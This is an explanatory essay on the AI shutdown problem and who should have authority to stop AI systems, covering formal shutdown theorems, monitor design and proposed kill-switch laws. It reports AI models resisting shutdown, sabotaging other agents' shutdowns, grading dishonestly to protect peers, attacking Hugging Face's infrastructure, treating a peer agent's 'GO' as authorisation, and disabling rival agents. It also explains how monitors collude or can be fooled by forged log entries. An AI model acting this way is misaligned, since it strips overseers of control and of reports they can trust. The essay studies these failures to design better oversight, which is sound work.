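*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) examines a formal argument by Krakovna and Kramar that a trained agent would probably avoid shutdown. They imagine an agent in a situation its training did not cover, and treat every goal that fits the training as equally likely. For each goal that makes shutdown the best choice, swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for some lasting activity gives an equally likely goal that favours that activity instead. If nine such activities are open to a very patient agent, it has roughly a one in ten chance of preferring shutdown.

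Thorstad objects that training carries over to new situations. A model that has learned not to steal a garden snake is also unlikely to steal an albino one, and a model that has often practised obeying shutdown requests would probably obey an unfamiliar one. That is a good reply to the arithmetic, but bad habits carry over too. OpenAI believes that its agents' unauthorised message boards began when agents that had learned to cooperate on shared tasks started cooperating on tasks they were supposed to do alone.

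### Three conditions that pull against each other

The shutdown problem is the problem of designing a useful agent that leaves its off switch in human hands. Soares and colleagues, who framed it in 2015, wanted an agent that tolerates or assists attempts to turn it off, does not deceive its programmers, tends to repair broken safety measures, and preserves all this as it changes. Thornley works with a narrower version:

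- The agent shuts down when someone presses the shutdown button.
- It does not try to prevent or cause the pressing of the button.
- It otherwise pursues its goals competently.

An agent that never does anything meets the first two conditions, but it is hard to meet the third as well. Thornley proves three theorems about agents that satisfy some innocuous-looking rules of consistent choice. Here, an agent "prefers" an outcome if it acts as if it did. An agent that prefers the button pressed or unpressed will try to bring about the state it prefers. An agent that discriminates finely enough between outcomes to be useful will often have one of these preferences. And the more patient an agent is, the more it will sacrifice now to influence the button later.

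To calculate the effect of patience, suppose an agent earns a reward of 1 for every hour it stays on, and can cut the chance of a permanent shutdown in the next hour from 50% to 10% by giving up some of its work.

| Weight given to each hour, compared with the hour before | Value of staying on after this hour | Most the agent would give up to protect itself |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.4 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 3.6 |
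| 0.99 | 99 | 39.6 |

A firm needs patient agents for long projects, so it can't solve the problem by making them short-sighted.

Thornley's second condition also rules out self-shutdown, because it forbids the agent from causing its own shutdown button to be pressed. Thorstad drops that half of the condition, arguing that it may be desirable for an agent to encourage shutdown if its actions would lead to a catastrophe.

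Thorstad also thinks the first theorem omits an important fact, which is that people usually ask an agent to shut down. A dog that wants to eat something foul from the pavement may still drop it when told to. A request to shut down gives an agent evidence that its plans may be dangerous, much as in the off-switch game, and an agent that cares at all about human wishes will not treat obeying and disobeying as equivalent. Thorstad concludes that the theorems do not show that an agent would resist an emphatic request when it is about to cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or something comparably bad.

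That conclusion seems right, but it concerns an extreme case. A firm also wants to stop an agent that is breaking into one server. That agent can care about human wishes in general and still be confident that the engineer has misunderstood the situation.

### Making shutdown the goal

In "Shutdown-Seeking AI", the philosophers Goldstein and Robinson propose an agent whose only final goal is its own shutdown. People make shutdown depend on useful work. For example, a firm might switch the agent off once it has sorted a year's invoices. Such an agent has no use for money, copies of itself or anything else that would keep it running. It also acts as its own tripwire, because if it became able to defeat the firm's safeguards, it would use that ability to switch itself off rather than escape.

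The agent may misbehave to get itself shut down. Sorting the invoices takes eight hours, while threatening a customer might bring a shutdown in ten minutes. Goldstein and Robinson argue that their proposal can overcome this problem, but the design leaves little room for error. If the firm gives the agent an easy, harmless way to switch itself off, the agent will use it at once and do no work. The harmless method therefore has to be harder than sorting the invoices but easier than scaring the firm into shutting it down, and the firm does not know how easy such a scare would be for the agent.

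If an agent misbehaves to get itself shut down, pausing it instead would help, since a pause only delays its goal. But a firm that discovers a truly dangerous agent will want to shut it down permanently, and a capable agent could predict that. The risk is probably greatest with an agent that is capable enough to frighten people but not to shut itself down.

### Making the agent neutral about how long it runs

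Thornley proposes an agent that has no preference between runs of different lengths. It can prefer one eight-hour run to another, but it never prefers an eight-hour run to a two-hour run, or vice versa.

*What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem* explains that this takes an unusual kind of preference. A useful agent will give something up to turn a poor result into a good one, but it should give up nothing to replace either result with a shutdown. If it rated both results as exactly equal to a shutdown, it would have to rate them as equal to each other, but it prefers the good one. The agent must instead have incomplete preferences, meaning that it can't rank shutdown against either result, as a person may be unable to rank two careers. A slightly higher salary in one career would settle the choice if the two were exactly equal, but not if the person can't rank them.

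The main criticism is that a clever agent can work around the gaps. Suppose that out of 100 runs, 40 would end in a shutdown, 40 in a poor result and 20 in a good one. The agent presses its own button in 10 of the runs heading for a poor result. It also blocks the button in 10 of the runs heading for a shutdown, and gets a good result in each. Shutdowns stay at 40, so the agent has not traded running time for anything, but good results rise from 20 to 30. The agent has also taken the decision away from the overseer in 20 runs.

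Thornley answers with an additional rule: the agent must never choose an option if another does at least as well for every possible time of shutdown and better for at least one. Suppose the agent earns 1 in the first hour and 2 in the second, if there is one, when it leaves the button alone. If it blocks the button, it spends the first hour doing so and earns 0, then 2. Leaving the button alone earns more whether the run lasts one hour (1 against 0) or two (3 against 2), so the agent leaves it alone, even though blocking it would make a second hour more likely.

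The rule prevents an agent from resisting shutdown only if resisting would set back its other goals. For example, an agent might copy its files to a second server to work faster, which would also make it harder to stop, and the rule would not forbid this. Soares and colleagues also wanted an agent to repair a broken shutdown button, but neutrality gives it no reason to do so.

Cullen and colleagues (2026) have trained small agents of this kind, which Thorstad describes. The agents collect coins on a grid and can step on a button that lengthens the game. During training, the reward shrinks if an agent keeps choosing games of the same length. The researchers measure neutrality as

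−Σ p(l) × log₂ p(l)

where p(l) is the probability that the agent's game has length l. With two possible lengths, an agent that picks each half the time scores 1, one that picks the longer game 90% of the time scores 0.47, and one that always picks it scores 0. The trained agents came close to the maximum, and also collected nearly as many coins as anyone could in a game of the length they had chosen.

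Thorstad objects that this measure of success ignores how many coins a neutral agent gives up. If a short game offers 1 coin and a long one 10, an ordinary agent gets 10 and a neutral agent averages 5.5. With five possible lengths and most of the coins in the longest, the neutral agent would get little more than a fifth of the coins. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from usefulness in the everyday sense. How much this matters depends on who sets the length of the run. A firm that gives its coding agent a fixed time limit would lose little, but the owner of a delivery robot that has to recharge its own battery doesn't want it to be neutral about recharging.

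### Training agents to give up

OpenAI's more modest plan, from August 2026, is for agents to ask for clarification or stop safely when a task is broken or impossible. The July incident shows the need for this, because 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from the 22% of ExploitGym (198 of 898 tasks) that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Some agents had already found the right answer but kept attacking Hugging Face for days because they misunderstood how the test would be marked.

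An agent that gets no reward for giving up has no reason to do so, but the right reward is hard to set. Suppose passing a task earns 1, failing earns 0, and cheating leads to a pass half the time. The reward for stopping must then be above 0.5 to beat cheating, but the agent will also abandon honest attempts with less than a 50% chance of success. If the grader instead subtracts 1 whenever it catches cheating, cheating earns 0 on average, so a stopping reward of 0.2 is enough. The agent then keeps trying as long as its honest chance of success is above 20%. Such a penalty requires graders that assess how an agent completed a task as well as whether it did, and OpenAI is expanding its use of them.

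Safe stopping is the most practical of these proposals because it uses ordinary training and deals with a fault that has already caused harm. It helps only if the agent recognises that it should stop and then stays stopped. In July, one agent paused before running code on Hugging Face's systems, reasoning that it should not harm real infrastructure. Another agent posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation and continued. OpenAI is now training its models to distrust such instructions, but it didn't report in its August summary how often the retrained agents stop.

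Trusting AI agents to shut down safely is harder when there are many of them. According to Homeland Security News Wire's *AI Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down*, about 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents on the message board took part in the attack. Even if 99% of the agents had stopped safely, about 12 would have carried on, and any one of them that broke in could have shared its passwords with others.

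### Models that kept working after a shutdown notice

Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies risks from AI, tested whether models accept a shutdown mid-task. Each model worked through simple maths problems until it received a notice that its computer would shut down when it asked for the next problem. Palisade counted a run as resistance if the model answered later problems anyway.

In 2025, OpenAI's o3 resisted shutdown in 79 of 100 runs in Palisade's first tests. ScienceAlert reported that a larger study covered 13 models from developers including OpenAI, xAI, Anthropic and Google. According to Thorstad, the three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs.

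Those rates come from runs without an instruction to allow shutdown. When the user's instructions told the models to allow it, GPT-5's rate fell to 0%, o3's to 2% and Grok 4's to 72%. With a clearer instruction to allow shutdown even if it interrupted the task, Grok 4's rate was still 67%. It fell to 2% when the instructions said that shutdown took priority over "literally any other instruction".

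Critics think the models resisted mostly out of confusion, because they had been told to finish the problems and nothing indicated that the shutdown took priority. When Rajamanoharan and Nanda of Google DeepMind explained that complying only required asking for the next problem, resistance disappeared in three leading models. It also disappeared when the researchers said that a more capable system was going to replace the model, which should have increased resistance if the model were trying to preserve itself.

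Palisade tried clearer instructions in 2025. Codex-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, was told to allow the shutdown even if its task was unfinished, and it still resisted in 47% of runs. Palisade doesn't think a survival drive explains this well. A habit of finishing tasks, learned in training that rewards little else, would account for most of the results.

Thorstad adds that the models were doing nothing harmful, that the study used a single kind of task, and that most of the resistance to clear instructions came from one model out of 13. The results are therefore weak evidence about catastrophes, but they are still relevant to an engineer on call at night. If she types "stop", her order conflicts with the agent's earlier instruction to finish the tests by morning, and she may not have time to explain which takes priority. A firm can settle that in advance by putting a standing rule about shutdown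 in every agent's instructions. In the experiments, such a rule removed nearly all the resistance in two of the three models.

Context also matters in other tests. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software that surround the public version of ChatGPT. The July tests ran without these, so an "artificial" setting can be one that a company actually uses.

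### Agents that protected other agents

In September 2026, Knecht, Schaller, Summerfield and Hagendorff, researchers at the universities of Stuttgart and Oxford, tested 17 models without giving them an unfinished task. They asked groups of agents only to explore their surroundings, where the agents could discover that another agent was about to be shut down. Agents sabotaged that shutdown in 38.3% of the multi-agent runs and 8.4% of the control runs, according to etailment's *KI-Agenten sabotieren Abschaltung in 38,3 Prozent der Versuche* (2026).

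Newspapers have sometimes misreported the figure. Stuttgarter Zeitung's *KI-Agenten sabotieren ihre eigene Abschaltung und sprechen von Mord* (2026), for instance, reports that 38% of agents sabotaged their own shutdown, when in fact this happened in 38% of runs.

The rate depended heavily on the setting:

| Change to the experiment | Effect on interference |
|---|---|
| More agents took part | More |
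| The shutdown looked more final | More |
| The agent to be shut down was a stranger | Less |
| The instructions forbade interference | Less, but not zero |
| The setting presented shutdown as routine | Much less |
| The agents had an unrelated task | Almost none |
| The agents' task itself triggered the shutdown | More again |

A habit of finishing tasks can't explain these results, because there was nothing to finish. But "explore your surroundings" is a vague order, and it may lead a model to treat the most dramatic thing it finds as its real assignment. Interference nearly disappeared when the models had an unrelated task, which supports that reading and suggests that most agents doing other work would not interfere with another agent's shutdown. The last row is less reassuring, because an AI monitor with a shutdown switch has the kind of task tested there.

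Some agents wrote of a right to self-defence, and one called the shutdown attempted murder. Models learn from human writing, which includes many stories about machines that resist being shut down, so these statements are weak evidence of what produced the behaviour. The researchers say the results do not show consciousness, the Bulgarian news site Actualno reports. They conclude that AI systems need safeguards they can't bypass.

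An earlier study put models in a role closer to the monitor's. Computer scientists at UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz set up an invented company where a model had to grade another model or manage the files that contained it. If the model did its job honestly, the company would shut the other one down. Fortune's Chinese edition reports that the researchers tested seven models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and three Chinese developers, and that all seven showed what the researchers call peer preservation. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) points out that many companies are starting to have one AI agent supervise and assess another. A supervising agent that expects a bad grade to lead to a shutdown might not grade truthfully.

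This study used an invented company rather than a real workplace, and nobody had told the models to let the shutdown happen. A follow-up, *Frontier models resist the shutdown of other models*, addresses both objections. It found the same behaviour in two real agent programs, Gemini CLI and OpenCode, and the models still resisted when the company's policy or the user's request included explicit instructions to comply. The scenarios are still invented, however, and scenarios written to reveal a behaviour will produce it more often than a firm's ordinary work would.

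### Does a separate AI monitor escape the objection?

Part of the objection does not apply to a separate monitor, which has not been working all night to finish the tests and so has no stake in the agent's plan. But the monitor may still have the same faults as the agent.

Suppose training leaves 1 model in 50 with a flaw that makes it treat any password it finds as fair to use. A firm that has an AI monitor watching an agent needs the monitor only when the agent has this flaw. In those cases, a monitor that is a copy of the agent's model always has the flaw too, while one trained entirely separately has it 1 time in 50. Tests on agents without the flaw, or on break-ins that both models recognise, would not reveal the difference.

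Buying the monitor from another developer helps, but developers train their models on much of the same text and with similar methods. The seven models in the peer-preservation study came from six developers, and all seven showed the behaviour.

A monitor with a shared blind spot fails to detect the danger, while a colluding monitor detects it but doesn't report it. These problems need different remedies, because a monitor trained to detect more dangers may be no more likely to report them. Collusion doesn't require a secret agreement. In the peer-preservation study, having information about what would happen to the other model was enough for the grading model to collude.

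*The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* shows in a formal model that agents can also be hard to stop together even if each accepts its own shutdown. For example, a firm might have one agent that runs a database and another with instructions to keep every service available. If an engineer stops the first, the second could restart it. Testing each agent separately would not reveal the problem, because neither resists its own shutdown.

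As with Salem's trip breakers, a backup helps less if it shares a fault with the original. If two monitors each miss 10% of dangerous runs for unrelated reasons, both will miss only 1% of those runs. If half of each monitor's misses come from a shared blind spot, both will miss about 5.3%, and adding a hundred more monitors with the same blind spot would not bring this below 5%.

Monitors that hear each other's opinions are even less independent. *How LLMs Compute the Right Answer, Then Match the Swarm’s Wrong One*, from the newsletter alphasignalai, describes an experiment on programming problems by Shehata and Li of the University of Waterloo. GPT-5.4 read a text claiming that two other models had agreed on an answer, which was wrong. In 74% of trials it worked out the right answer and then gave the wrong one, and its accuracy fell from 100% to 23%. The other models did not exist, so an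 agent might achieve the same effect by adding a false line to a log saying that two reviewers had approved its run.

Real discussion among models can also go wrong. Flint et al. (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, find that interaction can magnify the biases of single models, create new ones or overturn a model's own preference, and that the effect changes unpredictably with group size. Ten models that confer may therefore judge worse than one. The earlier gain from having three engineers vote depended on their making mistakes independently, which models that confer may not do.

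### What independence would take

One lesson in OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* is that the controls for preventing, detecting and limiting an attack must be independent of one another. For an AI monitor, this means being trained separately from the agent and using evidence from outside the agent's reach. The monitor should have its own passwords, and the agent should have no way to send it messages. If there are several monitors, each should give its verdict before seeing the others'.

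The experiments on peer preservation also suggest that the monitor should not control the switch. A firm can ask the monitor whether the run used a server outside its list, and have an ordinary program pause the run if the answer is yes. The monitor then only answers a factual question, which resembles the unrelated task that nearly eliminated interference in the Stuttgart and Oxford study. A capable model might still infer how its answers will be used, so the firm should also present pauses as routine, which they should be anyway.

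A firm can measure how independent two monitors are by planting dangerous runs and counting how many both miss. Suppose it plants 200 and each monitor misses 20. If their faults are unrelated, they should both miss the same run only about twice. If they share ten misses, the second monitor adds much less than its own record suggests. The planted runs should include some that both monitors previously missed but a fixed limit or a person caught, because a test made up only of dangers the monitors can already detect will make them look more independent than they are.

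An agent's decision to stop also deserves more trust than its decision to continue. Suppose an agent stops itself in 30% of dangerous runs, and a monitor whose failures are independent of the agent's catches 95%. If either can stop the run, the share of dangerous runs that are missed falls from 5% with the monitor alone to 3.5%. If both have to agree, they stop only 28.5% of dangerous runs. A firm can therefore accept an agent's decision to stop, at least where a pause does little harm, while giving no weight to its decision to continue. It can likewise disregard a monitor's "all clear" once a run has exceeded a fixed limit.

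A working AI agent should not have the power to shut down the agents it works alongside, since it may use that power when they get in its way. In August 2026, Anthropic described an experiment in which three agents had orders to rewrite the same program, each in a different language. According to Slashdot's *Anthropic Discovers AI Agents Given Conflicting Instructions Soon Tried to Sabotage*, all the models tested quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose, and began to disable one another's accounts and processes.

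Homeland Security News Wire recommends that organisations run a "stand-down drill" before giving agents access to important systems. While the agents are working as a team, the organisation orders them to stop, then checks that they are inactive and can no longer reach any system, regardless of what they reply. Because interference was more common among agents that had interacted before, a firm that uses an AI monitor should also test whether the monitor reports an agent it has worked with for weeks.

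## Who should have the authority to stop an AI system?

In the server case, the engineer on call was fairly sure of the break-in 20 minutes before she ended the run. She waited because the run belonged to another team, so a better monitor would not have saved that time. The same problem arises between companies and governments, neither of which is a neutral judge.

### Who pays for a wrong decision

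An overseer usually gives more weight to losses to her own organisation than to harm to strangers. The legal scholar Kolt (2024) argues that leading AI companies face heavy pressure to outpace their competitors and are unlikely to bear the social cost of the harm their systems do.

In the earlier example, a dangerous run did 20 times as much harm as a wrong stop, so the threshold for stopping was 4.8%. But if strangers bear nine-tenths of the harm from a dangerous run, it harms the company only twice as much as a wrong stop, and the company's own threshold rises to 33%. The company would then let a run continue after an alert with an 8.7% chance of being right, even if everyone there read the evidence correctly.

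A regulator may have the opposite bias, because the losses from a wrong stop fall on the company and its customers. If she counts only a tenth of those losses, her threshold drops to 0.5%. A government can also have political reasons to leave a system on, such as wanting its own companies to stay ahead of foreign ones.

When customers depend on an AI system, stopping it does more harm to everyone, so a company that hesitates for their sake is not simply being greedy. TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) notes that a shutdown power raises worries about business continuity. Competition matters a great deal when a company is considering a pause of several months, but it matters less in an emergency than it seems to, because no competitor gains much from a half-hour pause.

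Governments are often slow. On August 10, 2026, 31 members of Congress sent OpenAI questions about the July attack. Alex Goryachev notes that the answers arrived on September 2, nine days after the deadline. Even an agency with clear authority may wait. The US aviation regulator grounded the Boeing 737 MAX on what Perez calls preliminary evidence, three days after the second crash and four and a half months after the first.

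When a government acts quickly, outsiders may be unable to tell whether it acted well. The June 12 order that led Anthropic to withdraw two models came three days after one of them was released to the public. Perez reports that the government never published the order, gave no specific national-security finding and did not state its legal basis. Anthropic accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but said it should do so through a statutory process "grounded in technical facts". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, told Reason that officials would be far more likely to misuse a shutdown law than to stop an intrusion with it (*'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, 2026).

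### Deciding before the crisis

A company can reduce some of these pressures by deciding in advance when to stop a system. For example, if the rule is to pause any run that leaves its permitted server, the team that owns the run has to explain why the rule should not apply, and the engineer has less reason to fear blame for a false alarm.

People write shutdown rules with past incidents in mind, so a rule can do harm in a case they didn't foresee. For example, a rule that ends every run with an unexpected internet connection might halt a transfer of hospital records halfway. People may also read a numerical limit as permission for anything below it. If the rule requires a shutdown once the damage reaches $1 million, someone under pressure may treat $900,000 as acceptable.

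A firm can avoid much of this with a one-sided rule, which lists cases in which staff must pause a system and leaves them free to pause it in any other case. The team needs written approval from a named person outside the project to keep the system running in a listed case. If the rule fits badly, it will then mostly cause unnecessary pauses, which cause little disruption if the firm has prepared for them. The firm has to write a different rule, such as switching to a backup, for the few systems that are dangerous to pause.

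Rules about who can stop an AI system don't help if the people under pressure can rewrite them. An engineer can't abolish her company's shutdown policy in the middle of the night, so it binds her fairly well, but the company's leaders can abolish it whenever they like.

### Pledges and pauses in 2026

Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it dropped the pledge when it rewrote its safety policy in February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

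A reasonable argument for that condition is that if a company pauses alone while a rival with weaker safeguards continues, the world may end up no safer. But at most one company can have a significant lead over all the others, so if every company adopted the condition, the rest would always continue, and in a close race none would pause.

The episode is good evidence that a voluntary pledge can give way to competition, the pressure it most needed to withstand. It is much weaker evidence about emergencies, because the pledge concerned the development of new models over months. A company that won't delay development for months may still be willing to stop a dangerous run within minutes.

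OpenAI's record suggests the opposite. On August 18, it announced that it had paused part of its training for two weeks, and according to its post *Path to Astra* (2026), it kept its largest planned training run on hold until August 28. A broader pause followed in late September. Reuters then reported, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026), that the company had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

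OpenAI probably lost a lot of money and time through these decisions, so companies don't always give in to commercial pressure. But it made all of them after the July attack had become public, when carrying on would also have hurt the company. They are therefore weak evidence of what a company does when nobody outside is watching. The decision of June 27, when staff let a suspicious run continue, is better evidence, although it was made by on-call staff and not by the company's leaders.

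OpenAI also stopped only training runs and unreleased models, which had no users who might object. Withdrawing a product that hospitals and businesses rely on would be harder, and Anthropic did so in June only after a government order.

Finally, OpenAI itself decided when to end each pause. An outsider can't tell whether it resumed because the danger had passed or because the delay had become too expensive. Perez finds that no leading developer's safety framework provides for halting a model that is already running, so there was no published standard for judging its decisions.

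### How often was authority the missing part?

Perez studied what stops AI systems in practice using the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near harms. The May 2026 version he used lists 1,480 incidents since 2003. He developed his classification rules on 80 of them, and two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, then classified the other 1,400 without access to each other's answers. Perez excluded 187 incidents in which AI was incidental to the harm, leaving 1,213.

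For each incident, the models recorded what stopped the system or, if nothing did, what could have. An action counted as a stop only if it interrupted the deployment while harm was still in progress. In 2016, for example, a security robot in a shopping mall ran into a small child and resumed its patrol. The mall withdrew its robots within days, but Perez does not count this as a stop because the harm was already complete.

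| What happened | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Someone or something stopped the system | 241 | 20% |
| A stop was available, but nobody used it | 340 | 28% |
| The technical means existed, but nobody had the legal or institutional authority | 506 | 42% |
| The technical means did not exist | 126 | 10% |

Nothing stopped the system in 972 incidents, or about 80%, although a usable stop was available in 340 of them. When a stop was available, people or machines failed to use it almost 60% of the time. The figures don't distinguish overseers who saw the danger and hesitated from those who never noticed it.

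Missing authority was the largest category. Perez's example is COMPAS, a program that American courts used to estimate whether defendants would reoffend. Critics documented its errors and racial bias for years, but no institution had the job of reviewing or suspending it. Of the 241 systems that did stop, a built-in technical cutoff stopped only 32. A company, regulator, court or infrastructure provider stopped the rest.

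For AI agents, however, the result is reversed. Perez found 35 incidents with autonomous systems in which a stop was possible but missing, and in 30 of these the missing part was technical. Most of the 30 involved vehicles or robots. Only six involved software agents, which is far too few to conclude much about the kind of agent in the server case. Resistance to being stopped appeared in two of the 1,213 incidents, one with a robotaxi and one with the chatbot Grok.

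The larger finding also depends on how Perez classified deepfakes and similar content. He treated the missing part as legal because no duty or remedy applied across borders, although he accepts that reliably screening such content isn't technically feasible. Giving more weight to that technical limit would move many cases into the last row. The two models agreed on whether a stop was feasible in only about 60% of incidents. When Perez rechecked 24 difficult cases where the models had agreed, he changed five.

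The 80% does not measure how often AI shutdowns fail in general, because an engineer who stops a system before it does harm rarely creates a public incident. But the study weakens the idea that a law need only require a switch. Such a law would address the 126 cases in the last row but do little for the 846 in which the system kept running even though someone had the technical means to stop it or could have used an existing power to do so.

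### Who would decide under the proposed laws

The AI Kill Switch Act would create a duty to have a switch and a power to order its use. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it in the US House on July 23, 2026. According to Perez, Congress had not enacted any such law by early October. The bill lapses if it hasn't passed when the current Congress ends in January 2027.

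The sponsor's draft of the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026) covers AI systems that a company offers to others, that earned it at least $500 million in the previous year, and whose computing power cost more than $100 million at market prices. The company would have to be able to stop the model from producing output, cut off users and shut the system down completely.

The Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these steps, in proportion to the danger, after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. Before that, the Secretary would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. Covered incidents include:

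- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut down
- unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million in damage
- a system's concealment of its abilities or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- loss of control, where a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend

Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* stresses that the company, not officials, would carry out a shutdown order. Officials would check that it had done so.

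A company that disobeyed an emergency order could be fined up to $20 million a day, compared with $2 million for other violations. That would be severe for the smallest covered company, which earns about $1.4 million a day from its system. But a company earning more than $20 million a day from a system, or $7.3 billion a year, would lose more by shutting it down than by paying the fine. It would still have another reason to obey, because the Attorney General could take it to court.

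The lawmakers cited the Hugging Face attack in support of the bill, but the draft may not cover a similar case. Its definition of a covered incident excludes events during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and the July attack grew out of a test. A court might decide that the exclusion no longer applied once the agents broke out. The model involved also had no customers, so OpenAI could argue that it had earned far less than $500 million from it. The draft is dated July 13, before the public knew about the attack. The Secretary could revise the definitions by rule.

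Another weakness is that the draft gives a company 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it. OpenAI's responders opened a security incident on July 5, so even if the rule had applied, the company could have reported it as late as July 20, a week after the intrusion ended.

The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu argues that no law guarantees that companies can shut down their most powerful models. That is a good reason for the first half of the bill, whatever one thinks of the Secretary's power in the second half. Thierer objects to the duty itself, arguing that companies may build only what satisfies the government.

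California has moved closer to giving someone the power to shut down AI systems, but has not done so. On September 18, Governor Gavin Newsom signed State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which asked a state agency for recommendations by November 16, including on whether to require a kill switch for the most advanced models and have an independent organisation regularly verify that it works. Kuang (2026) points out in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* that Newsom had vetoed a kill-switch requirement in 2024.

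The agency's report proposes letting state officials halt a model if there is compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing human control. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, the order would take effect immediately, but the developer could ask a court to suspend it. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removes the threat. They could act before an incident occurred, whereas the Secretary would have to wait for one under the federal draft.

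CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* describes the power as a backup for when a company refuses to act. The report would also shorten the deadline for reporting critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours. Under that deadline, officials would have received an incident report by July 7, four days before the agents first took data from Hugging Face, if OpenAI had recognised the incident as critical.

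All of this needs legislation, and lawmakers could introduce bills starting December 7. California's Legislative Analyst's Office describes a separate proposed ballot measure that would create a commission with the power to issue emergency orders. CalMatters reports that observers widely expect Newsom to run for president, which gives him a reason to look tough on AI companies. That incentive is a reason to want a court involved, though it doesn't make his proposal wrong.

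Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires that people overseeing a high-risk system be able to interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt "in a safe state". This requirement doesn't apply yet, because the EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Perez objects that the Act leaves open what evidence justifies a suspension and when operation may resume.

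Article 93 lets the European Commission ask the provider of a general-purpose model, such as those behind chatbots, to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A power to take a model off the market would have been of little use in July, when the model was still inside OpenAI. The Act's reporting rules have a similar gap. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains that legislators wrote the definition of a "serious incident" for AI systems and never adapted it to models. Of the harms the definition lists, only serious harm to property or the environment could plausibly describe the Hugging Face attack.

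| Rule or proposal | Who makes the trigger decision | Grounds for a stop | Rule on restarting |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act (draft) | The Secretary of Homeland Security | A covered incident has occurred | None |
| California's November proposal | State officials, subject to a court | Imminent catastrophe or serious risk of losing control | Officials lift the order once the imminent danger has passed |
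| EU AI Act, Article 14 | The people overseeing the system | Left to their judgement | None |
| EU AI Act, Article 93 | The European Commission | The Commission considers the measure necessary | None |

None of these rules requires or forbids an automatic trigger. Article 14 requires that a person be able to stop the system, but it also allows a machine to stop it sooner. The government powers all depend on an official's decision, so they suit stops that can wait hours or days. Decisions about faster stops remain with the company.

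A law could improve those fast decisions without dictating what triggers them. It could require each company to write down what makes it pause a system, who may make exceptions and how often it tests the arrangement. Outside auditors could check what the companies write, though auditors have reasons to be lenient. Rif Saurous of METR told a California hearing that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies they assess. The California report suggests that officials assign auditors to companies, so that a strict auditor doesn't have to worry about losing the next contract.

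### Who answers for a wrong stop?

When an automatic stop turns out to be a false alarm, the natural party to answer for it is the company that chose the monitor, set its criterion and connected it to the switch, even though nobody may have made a decision at the time of the stop. The company can recover money from the monitor's supplier if their contract allows. The engineer on call should not have to answer for a stop she didn't make, because that would give her a reason to turn the automatic trigger off.

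US courts often judge carelessness by asking whether a precaution would have cost less than the harm it could be expected to prevent. Suppose false alarms shut down a hospital's AI system twice a year, doing $50,000 of harm each time, and a backup would reduce that to $10,000. The backup would prevent $80,000 of harm a year, so going without it is careless if it costs $30,000. On this reasoning, a company is more often at fault for failing to prepare for false alarms than for having one.

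Liability also affects how sensitive a company makes its monitor. Many service contracts make a provider pay when its service goes down. If a company pays for every false stop while strangers bear the harm from misses, it has a reason to choose a strict criterion for stopping the system. In the earlier example, the strict criterion cut false alarms to a tenth but nearly quadrupled the misses.

Courts or lawmakers could correct this by making it more expensive for companies to miss harmful behavior or less expensive to pause a system briefly. In November, California's attorney general sued OpenAI to hold it legally responsible for its agents' cyberattacks, and a successful case would make missing such behavior more expensive. Contracts could exempt short pauses from penalties if the company followed a written rule and kept the evidence. That exemption shouldn't cover long outages, or companies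 would have little reason to improve an inaccurate monitor.

A mistaken government order is harder to correct. The federal draft provides no compensation for the company or its customers, and it doesn't protect the company if customers sue it for obeying. The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order stays in force meanwhile. If the Secretary doesn't reply within five days, the request is considered denied. The company can also challenge the order in a federal appeals court within 60 days.

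### Who may turn it back on?

The draft has no procedure for ending an order once the company has fixed the fault. A company that finds the cause on the tenth day has missed the deadline for asking the Secretary to reconsider, so the order stays in place unless the Secretary acts or a court intervenes. The staged return of Anthropic's models in June and July was more orderly, but there was no published rule on what Anthropic had to prove.

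California's proposal at least requires officials to lift an order when the imminent danger has passed, and the state's emergency office would investigate after each order. But the officials who ordered the stop would also judge whether the danger had passed. They have a reason to delay, because they may lose their jobs if they restart a system too early, while a late restart harms mostly other people.

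A company has the opposite temptation, to restart too soon, because every extra day of shutdown costs it money. Government and company stops therefore need different defaults. A government order could lapse after two weeks unless officials show a court that the danger remains. A company's own stop should last until someone outside the project has seen the evidence and approved the restart.
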